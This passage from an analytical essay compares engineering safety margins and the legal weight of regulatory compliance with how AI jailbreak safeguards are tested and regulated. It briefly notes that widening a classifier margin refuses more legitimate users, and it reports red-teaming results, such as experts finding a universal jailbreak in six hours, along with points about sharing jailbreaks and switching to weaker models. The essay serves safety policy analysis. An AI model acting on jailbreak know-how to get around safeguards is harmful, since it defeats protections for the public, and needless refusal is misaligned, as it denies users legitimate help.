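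A safety margin could also be measured by the time needed to break a safeguard. A FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, uses the time its speaker's team needed to break each model as an admittedly rough measure. It reports that some safeguards have improved considerably, though all remained vulnerable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

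FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, as it says it did. But experts who can learn from each response may also succeed where a fixed list of attacks fails, so a safety margin measured against the list would not necessarily hold against them.

| Unit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $58 to over $14,000 in FAR.AI's test | assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools |
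| Time | six expert hours for GPT-5.5 | depends on which experts do the work |
| Skill | the Forum's scores for ease of discovery and deployment | each score is a judgement on a four-point scale |

Money, time and skill don't convert easily into one another. At $200 an hour, AISI's six hours would cost $1,200, about 20 times FAR.AI's average for Grok. Yet most attackers could raise $1,200 more easily than find experts like AISI's. A useful requirement would therefore have to specify all three.

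Testing also gives only an upper limit on a safeguard's capacity. AISI broke the safeguards in six hours, which showed that six hours of expert work were enough, but another team might have needed only two. Engineers who break a wing in a test, by contrast, learn the load at which that wing fails.

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it. If one person spends $14,000 to find a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 others, the cost is about $14 each. A high cost of discovery therefore protects a system for long only if the developer notices the attack and fixes the weakness before the jailbreak spreads. The safety margin depends partly on how quickly the developer responds, which a test before release does not measure.

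Attackers can also choose among models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If all four models in FAR.AI's test could give the same help, the price of that help would be $58, even if breaking Fable 5 cost $1 million. In practice, the strongest models can do things that weaker ones can't, so their safeguards still matter. But a safety margin for one model does not establish one for the public, just as reinforcing the strongest item in a nuclear plant does not raise the plant's HCLPF.

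Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" in a different sense. Its classifiers, AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, also block many harmless ones that resemble them, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which meant refusing more legitimate users. A wider margin probably makes attacks harder, but its width does not show how much harder. To measure that, developers would have to attack the model with both the narrow and the wide margin and compare the effort needed.

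Nobody has yet set the level of attacker that safeguards must stop. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. The required level should rise with a model's capabilities, because more capable models attract more capable attackers. A safeguard that stops novices may be enough for a model that can help only novices, but not for one that could replace a specialist on a well-funded team.

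### Whether testing can show strength at all

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1969 that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but not their absence. Similarly, no number of failed attacks on an AI safeguard proves that the next one will fail. The problem is greater for safeguards because attackers can write requests in endless ways. FAR.AI's techniques alone allow more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tried 1,500.

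The statistics don't answer this objection, because the rule of three puts an upper bound on the success rate only for attacks drawn from the same pool as the test, and a new technique lies outside that pool. The 58,000 clean trials in the example would provide no information about a method that someone invents next month. Similarly, a bridge can pass every check for static wind and then fail by twisting, but attackers, unlike wind, deliberately search for weaknesses that the tests missed.

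Defenders of testing can reply that systems can still be ranked by the effort needed to break them. Burglars can defeat any lock, yet a lock that takes an expert an hour is better than one that takes a minute. FAR.AI's results support this. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their cost formula, and the models stayed in the same order even though the typical cost of attacking Grok ranged from about $120 to $925. The random and expert attacks also produced similar rankings of the weakest combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order.

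The reply is correct but limited. The results of random and expert attacks agree partly because both sets used the same techniques, but a gap between 385 jailbreaks and none is too large for the choice of attacks to explain. A government that buys AI services could reasonably use such a ranking to exclude the weakest models.

However, a ranking can't separate the two models with no breaks, and the model at the top may still be too weak. Turning a ranking into a margin requires stating how strong the attackers are. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a kind of security problem, organisations need a shared way to describe severity so they know what to fix first. Such a scale helps them manage repeated breaks, but a developer that needs one has accepted that breaks will continue.

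### A duty to test and a required result

The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing but sets no required result, so developers can comply with very different amounts of effort. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release.

Suppose a team of testers would find a serious break once in every 40 hours of work on average. The team has an 82% chance of finding nothing in one eight-hour day, but only a 5% chance in three 40-hour weeks. A developer that allows one day of testing will therefore usually report fewer serious breaks than a developer that allows three weeks, even though both have tested their safeguards and the safeguards are equally weak.

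| | Duty to test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass shows | someone attacked the system, and the developer dealt with what they found | the system withstood a specified set of attacks |
| Easiest way to pass with weak safeguards | test briefly | prepare only for the specified attacks |
| What it can reveal | any weakness the testers think of | only weaknesses that the specified attacks exploit |

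A duty to test has the advantage of leaving skilled testers free to follow whatever looks promising, which is how AISI found its jailbreak in GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed its safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version itself, so although the process had worked until then, the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for the final result. A boiler maker who rewelds a vessel after testing it can't pass by reporting that the new weld should hold.

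The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants both to hold security exercises and to be able to defeat a specified attacker, called the design-basis threat, so a plant that loses an exercise must correct the weakness. AI regulators could similarly specify an attacker's money, hours and skill, and require independent testers with at least those resources to attack the version that the public will use. If regulators wanted a safety margin, they could give the testers several times the attacker's resources. The testers would have to repeat the work when the model, its safeguards or the known methods of attack changed, and SecureBio's results suggest that safeguards can change within a day.

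## Deciding what compliance proves to a regulator or a court

When a regulator wants a plant strengthened, or an injured driver sues a carmaker, the owner or maker often replies that it followed the rules. Legal systems differ in how much weight they give that reply.

| What compliance proves | Main example |
|---|---|
| The system is safe enough, unless new information shows otherwise | American nuclear plants |
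| Injured people cannot sue on certain grounds | medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully reviewed |
| The maker has one piece of evidence in its favour | most product liability law in the United States and the European Union |
| The owner has met only part of its duty | British health and safety law |

### Presumed safe

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase. The NRC presumes that a plant provides this protection if it complies with the regulations and its own licence. The agency explained in the Federal Register (1988) that this presumption can fail if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, a much greater chance of a known one, or "insufficient margins and backup capability".

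A backfit is a change that the NRC orders at a plant it has already licensed. In *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described opposing complaints about the first backfit rule, from 1970. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force reported in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have made plants less safe.

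In 1985 the NRC issued a rule that required most backfits to bring a substantial gain in safety that justified the cost. The court struck it down because it allowed the NRC to consider costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The judges held that, under the Act, cost is irrelevant up to the level of adequate protection, and they quoted an earlier decision by the NRC's predecessor that a plant is "no safer because it is needed". The NRC may require more than adequate protection, and may weigh the cost when it does.

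The same court upheld a revised rule two years later, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). Under the current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC has to answer three questions:

1. Does the plant break a rule, its licence or a written commitment? If so, the NRC may order a correction without comparing costs and benefits.
2. Is the change necessary for adequate protection, or does it redefine what is adequate? If so, the NRC again makes no such comparison, and it must order any change that adequate protection requires.
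3. If neither applies, would the change increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost? The NRC may order it only if the answer is yes.

Suppose a $50 million flood barrier at a nuclear plant would avoid an expected loss of $20 million. The owner has to build it if the plant needs it for adequate protection; otherwise, the NRC can't require it. The decision therefore depends on what counts as adequate protection, which the NRC has not defined numerically. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked for a definition, and other commenters wanted "real numbers". The NRC answered in 1988 that methods for calculating risk were not yet good enough and that it would rely on engineering judgement, case by case. It now expects new reactors to withstand 1.67 times their design earthquake, but that figure does not define adequate protection for existing plants.

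A group of power companies claimed at the time that the NRC had never ordered a backfit on the ground that compliance was not enough. If so, the presumption had not yet failed in practice, but it did after Fukushima. In 1987 the Union had complained that cost was blocking improvements to the Mark I containment, an American design whose performance after core damage was very uncertain. NRC staff judged the overall risk acceptable, so they could take cost into account. Five of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors had Mark I containments. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants with Mark I or similar containments to have vents that would work in a prolonged loss of power, and it treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection. Many of these plants had voluntarily added simpler vents, but no earlier rule had required the kind that the NRC now ordered.

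The presumption applies to whatever the rules require at the time, and the NRC is rewriting them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that would define design-basis events around "credible, realistic risks" and let companies propose alternatives to fixed limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Some old limits are probably too cautious, because engineers set them before they had good computer models. But excess caution was one source of the strength that protected Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna. If the NRC removes it, a compliant plant may have less margin under the same legal presumption.

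### When compliance bars a lawsuit

American states let people sue the makers of dangerous products, and a jury that finds a design defective effectively sets a safety standard. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal law can override state law and block these lawsuits.

Charles Riegel suffered permanent disabilities when a balloon catheter burst during surgery to open an artery. The FDA had approved the device in 1994, and it burst after over-inflation, according to the Federalist Society. The label set a limit of 8 atmospheres, and Riegel's doctor had inflated the balloon to 10. Makers normally choose this limit so that they can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of balloons will survive it. A limit chosen this way is good evidence of strength at 8 atmospheres, but it doesn't show how many balloons would survive 10.

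In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the family, so no jury decided whether the catheter should have had more strength to spare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, full FDA approval of a device bars state claims that would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements.

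The Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker in 1996. FindLaw's *When does federal law preempt state law in tort cases* points out that the pacemaker had been exempt from full review, whereas the FDA had considered practically every aspect of Riegel's catheter. The Court put the average full review at 1,200 hours and the shorter procedure used for the pacemaker at 20. The protection a manufacturer gets from compliance therefore depends partly on how closely the agency reviewed the device.

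Three other decisions show how much depends on the purpose of the rule.

| Case | Product | Could the suit go ahead? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) | car without an airbag | no | regulators wanted a mix of safety devices |
| *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) | balloon catheter | no | the law barred additional state requirements |
| *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) | anti-nausea drug | yes | the maker could have strengthened its warning |
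| *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) | minivan with a lap belt in one rear seat | yes | keeping a choice of belts was not an important aim |

Alexis Geier was wearing her seat belt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree, and she was seriously hurt. The federal standard required only 10% of that year's cars to have airbags or other automatic protection. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a jury could not require airbags in her car, because this would have interfered with the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately chosen to introduce several devices gradually, partly because it feared that the public would turn against airbags if every car had to have one. The majority relied on this conflict and did not find that Geier's car was safe enough. The dissenting judges considered the standard a minimum that a jury could exceed.

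Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected a drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. The Supreme Court upheld her verdict against the manufacturer by six votes to three. It reasoned that the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and that it knew more about its drug than the FDA, which had about 11,000 drugs to monitor.

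According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Williamson v. Mazda*, many lower courts had read *Geier* broadly and barred suits whenever a federal rule gave manufacturers a choice. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor*. A passenger had died in a seat with only a lap belt, which the rule allowed mainly because shoulder belts there would have cost more. Nearly every safety standard takes cost into account, so if cost were enough to bar lawsuits, almost every minimum standard would also be a maximum.

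### When compliance is only evidence

The Justice Department's *Geier v. American Honda* quotes the "saving clause" in American vehicle safety law, under which compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". For example, the maker of a car that meets the minimum standard for brakes can still face a claim that the car should have had antilock brakes.

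Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective with respect to the danger that the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may count this in the maker's favour but can still find a defect. Pre-emption is a separate question of federal law, and it "nullifies otherwise operational state law", according to a passage quoted in Barney (2005).

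The *Restatement* allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive in some cases. It lists circumstances that support doing so, none of which was present in a failure described earlier.

| What supports relying on compliance | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| The rule is recent | the Titanic's lifeboat table, whose top category began at 10,000 tons |
| The rule addresses the danger that caused the harm | Tacoma Narrows, which engineers had checked for steady wind but not for twisting |
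| Experts considered the question fully and fairly | station blackout in Japan, where the regulator asked plant operators to justify leaving it out |
| The maker did not mislead the regulator | Hamaoka, where the owner falsified earthquake data |

These four questions are useful to anyone judging a certificate, in court or elsewhere. A certificate that passes all four still establishes only the margin built into the rule, but the reader can be more confident that the margin exists.

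Engineers face a similar standard when they design buildings. A city may still enforce an old edition of a code after a stricter one has come out. Kelley explains that professional care requires the stricter edition if most engineers working there would know of the change and agree that designers should follow it. An engineer can therefore comply with the city's law and still be negligent.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Compliance is one of several factors the court considers in deciding whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect.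 Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

Under the directive, a maker also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates, or by the lack of necessary updates, while it controls the product. It can't reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. But the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for lost profits.

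An AI developer that tests its model as the AI Act requires could still lose such a case, because the Act does not require the model to achieve any particular result. Signing the EU's Code of Practice would not guarantee a win either, because adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the Act.

### A duty to do more

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators describe this as reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road gave way. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably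 have done more.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill five people. A new valve would remove 90% of that risk for the plant's remaining 30 years. It would save an expected 0.00009 × 5 × 30 = 0.0135 lives, worth £27,000 at £2 million a life. A £60,000 valve would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the owner must spend up to £81,000, and so must fit the valve. British law sets no fixed multiple, but regulators expect a higher one where the risk is greater.

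In practice, British inspectors usually start by asking whether the owner follows recognised good practice, and for ordinary hazards they often accept that as enough. The duty matters most where codes don't cover a hazard or are old. A British owner in TEPCO's position would have struggled to justify leaving switchgear in an unsealed basement after calculating that a wave could reach 15 metres, because watertight doors cost little compared with a meltdown.

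The United States has applied a similar principle to radiation for about 50 years. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses under fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The limit for most workers is 50 millisieverts a year. If the risk of fatal cancer is about 4% per sievert, a common estimate for adults, a worker who received 50 millisieverts every year for 40 years would have an added risk of about 8%, compared with 0.16% for one who received 1 millisievert a year. Both doses are within the limit, but ALARA is meant to keep doses closer to the lower one.

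In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits. According to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), stricter protection would apply as doses approached the limits. Nieh says the agency is "removing the ambiguity" without lowering the standard. The NRC also says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. But Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC kept the linear model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, and found no scientific basis for a level below which radiation is certainly safe.

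If the linear model is right, every dose under the limit still adds some risk, so the duty to go lower has a clear purpose. The proposal's multi-year caps could prevent the worst case in the example, and industry habits may keep most doses low. If the NRC adopts the change, its dose records will show whether employers let doses rise toward the limit once they are no longer required to keep them far below it.

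### How a safety case works

A British owner of a nuclear plant or an oil platform has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers build one in roughly this order:

1. Describe the system and where it will operate.
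2. List the hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. State a main claim, such as "this platform is safe enough to operate", and divide it into smaller claims about each hazard.
4. Give evidence for each small claim and an argument for why the evidence supports it.
5. Look for reasons the argument could be wrong, and fix the system or the argument.
6. Update the case whenever the system or its use changes, until it is retired.

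An owner who only has to meet a minimum standard can stop reducing risk once they meet it, whereas a safety case requires the owner to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case can therefore cover hazards that no rule mentions, but its value depends on how honestly the owner looks for them.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems had finished about two years earlier should have identified this danger.

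Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. Because everyone could point to a completed document, they had less reason to examine the aircraft.

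Haddon-Cave wanted a shorter "risk case" that would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected the idea. Renaming the document would have changed little by itself. An independent adviser who read the reports and inspected the duct would have had a much better chance of finding the danger.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has drafted templates. One template argues that a model can't do much harm through cyberattacks. Its main claim, that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two smaller claims, that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

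Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how sure anyone could be of such a claim. They took a seven-part fragment of the argument, in which every part had to hold. A full safety case has many more parts. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and 95% in each part would give only 70% in the whole.

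If two independent arguments for the same claim each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But if both rely on the same test, one mistake in that test can invalidate both. Barrett and colleagues also suggest having language models estimate the probabilities instead of a panel of experts. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong in the same direction every time.

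Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases from the viewpoint of older industries, arguing that most begin when a finished model is about to be released and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft safe by reducing its dangers throughout design and construction, and test flights only add to the evidence that it is safe. An AI safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods and how the company makes decisions.

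A developer has more to show than its test results. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers choose the thickness of each part of a wing and can calculate its strength, whereas AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it can do. Until they can predict a model's abilities from its training, their argument will have to rely more on tests than the argument for a wing does.

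Others doubt that AI companies should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases encourage poor reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* warns that a developer could stop testing once it has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe bad safety cases, because a proper one collects evidence about risk throughout a system's life. But the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to do that. The critics' worry is reasonable for any company that writes its own case under pressure to release a product, especially where no outsider has the access and authority to reject the case.

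Some AI researchers have proposed turning good safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of a safety argument, which is to fit one system in one setting, and would create a new minimum that developers could meet without thinking about their own model. But a regulator has little to compare a safety case with. Barrett and colleagues note that carmakers and aircraft software firms have standards for how much checking a given level of risk requires, while AI developers have to decide for themselves.

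### How far compliance should protect a maker

One argument for giving compliance more weight is predictability. A carmaker can design to one federal standard but not to the verdicts of juries in 50 states, which may conflict. The majority in *Geier* warned that "too many different safety-standard cooks" could cause confusion and occasional danger.

A regulator can also consider everyone a design affects, while a jury mainly sees the person it hurt. Suppose a flexible catheter bursts and kills one patient in 1,000. A stiffer one never bursts, but it fails to reach the blockage in four patients in 1,000, who die. The flexible design saves three more lives per 1,000 patients, yet a jury that hears only from the family of the patient whose catheter burst may find it defective. Justice Scalia made a similar argument in *Riegel*. Since no system is free of risk, someone has to decide how much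 is acceptable, and an agency that answers to elected officials has a better claim to do so than a jury chosen for one case.

The case against making compliance a complete defence is that rules become outdated and manufacturers tend to stop at the minimum. With such a defence, a carmaker would lose $2 million by adding a $20 part to 100,000 cars, even if the part would prevent two deaths. Without it, if each death leads to a $4 million claim and half the claims succeed, the carmaker expects to save $4 million in compensation, so it has a reason to add the part before a regulator notices the danger. Lawsuits can also uncover documents that a regulator has never seen.

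Evidence supports both arguments. Carmakers strengthened the side that IIHS tested, and several airliners broke within 3% of the required load, so designers build close to known requirements. But the backfit complaints show that demands for more safety can waste money or even add danger. The *Restatement* takes a sensible middle position by giving compliance more weight when a rule is recent, specific and carefully made.

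By that test, compliance with today's AI rules deserves limited weight. The rules are recent, but most require a process without setting a required level of strength, so they contain no public decision about acceptable risk for a court to defer to.

### An honest margin claim

Whoever says that a compliant system has strength to spare could state the claim in this form:

*Against [demand], this system has a margin of at least [size] before it fails by [failure mode]. The confidence in this claim is [percentage]. The claim expires on [date], or as soon as [change].*

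The figures below are invented.

| | Road bridge | AI model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | 2,000 kN on the most heavily loaded girder, including its own weight | one expert working for 10 hours with public access to the model |
| **Failure mode** | the girder breaks in bending | the expert finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons |
| **Size** | at least 500 kN (factor 1.25) | at least 150 hours (factor 16), measured to the average time needed |
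| **Confidence** | 95% | 95% |
| **Expiry** | in six years, or when anyone adds weight or inspectors find serious rust | in 30 days, or when the model, its safeguards or the known attacks change |

For the bridge, engineers estimated an average strength of 3,000 kN with a standard deviation of 300 kN. Subtracting 1.65 standard deviations leaves about 2,500 kN, which is 500 kN more than the demand. For the AI model, outside experts worked for 480 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If breaks occur at a constant rate, then by the rule of three that rate is at most 3 in 480 hours. A break would therefore take at least 160 hours on average, which is 150 hours more than the attacker has.

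The weaker system has the larger safety factor. The girder has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of being too weak for its load. An attacker who needs 160 hours on average to break the system has a 6% chance of breaking it within 10 hours. With 100 such attackers working independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed in that time. The demand entry therefore has to include how many attackers the developer expects, just as a bridge's includes how many trucks may cross at once.

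In both columns, the 95% covers only the uncertainty in the calculation. If there is also a 5% chance that the method itself is wrong, for example because the engineers misunderstood how the girder carries its load, confidence falls to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

An owner who has only a certificate can often identify the demand and the failure mode from the rule. The owner can also work out the size of the required margin from a rule like the scaffold's, but not from one that requires only a process. The owner can't determine confidence or expiry until someone checks how the system was built and what condition it is in now.
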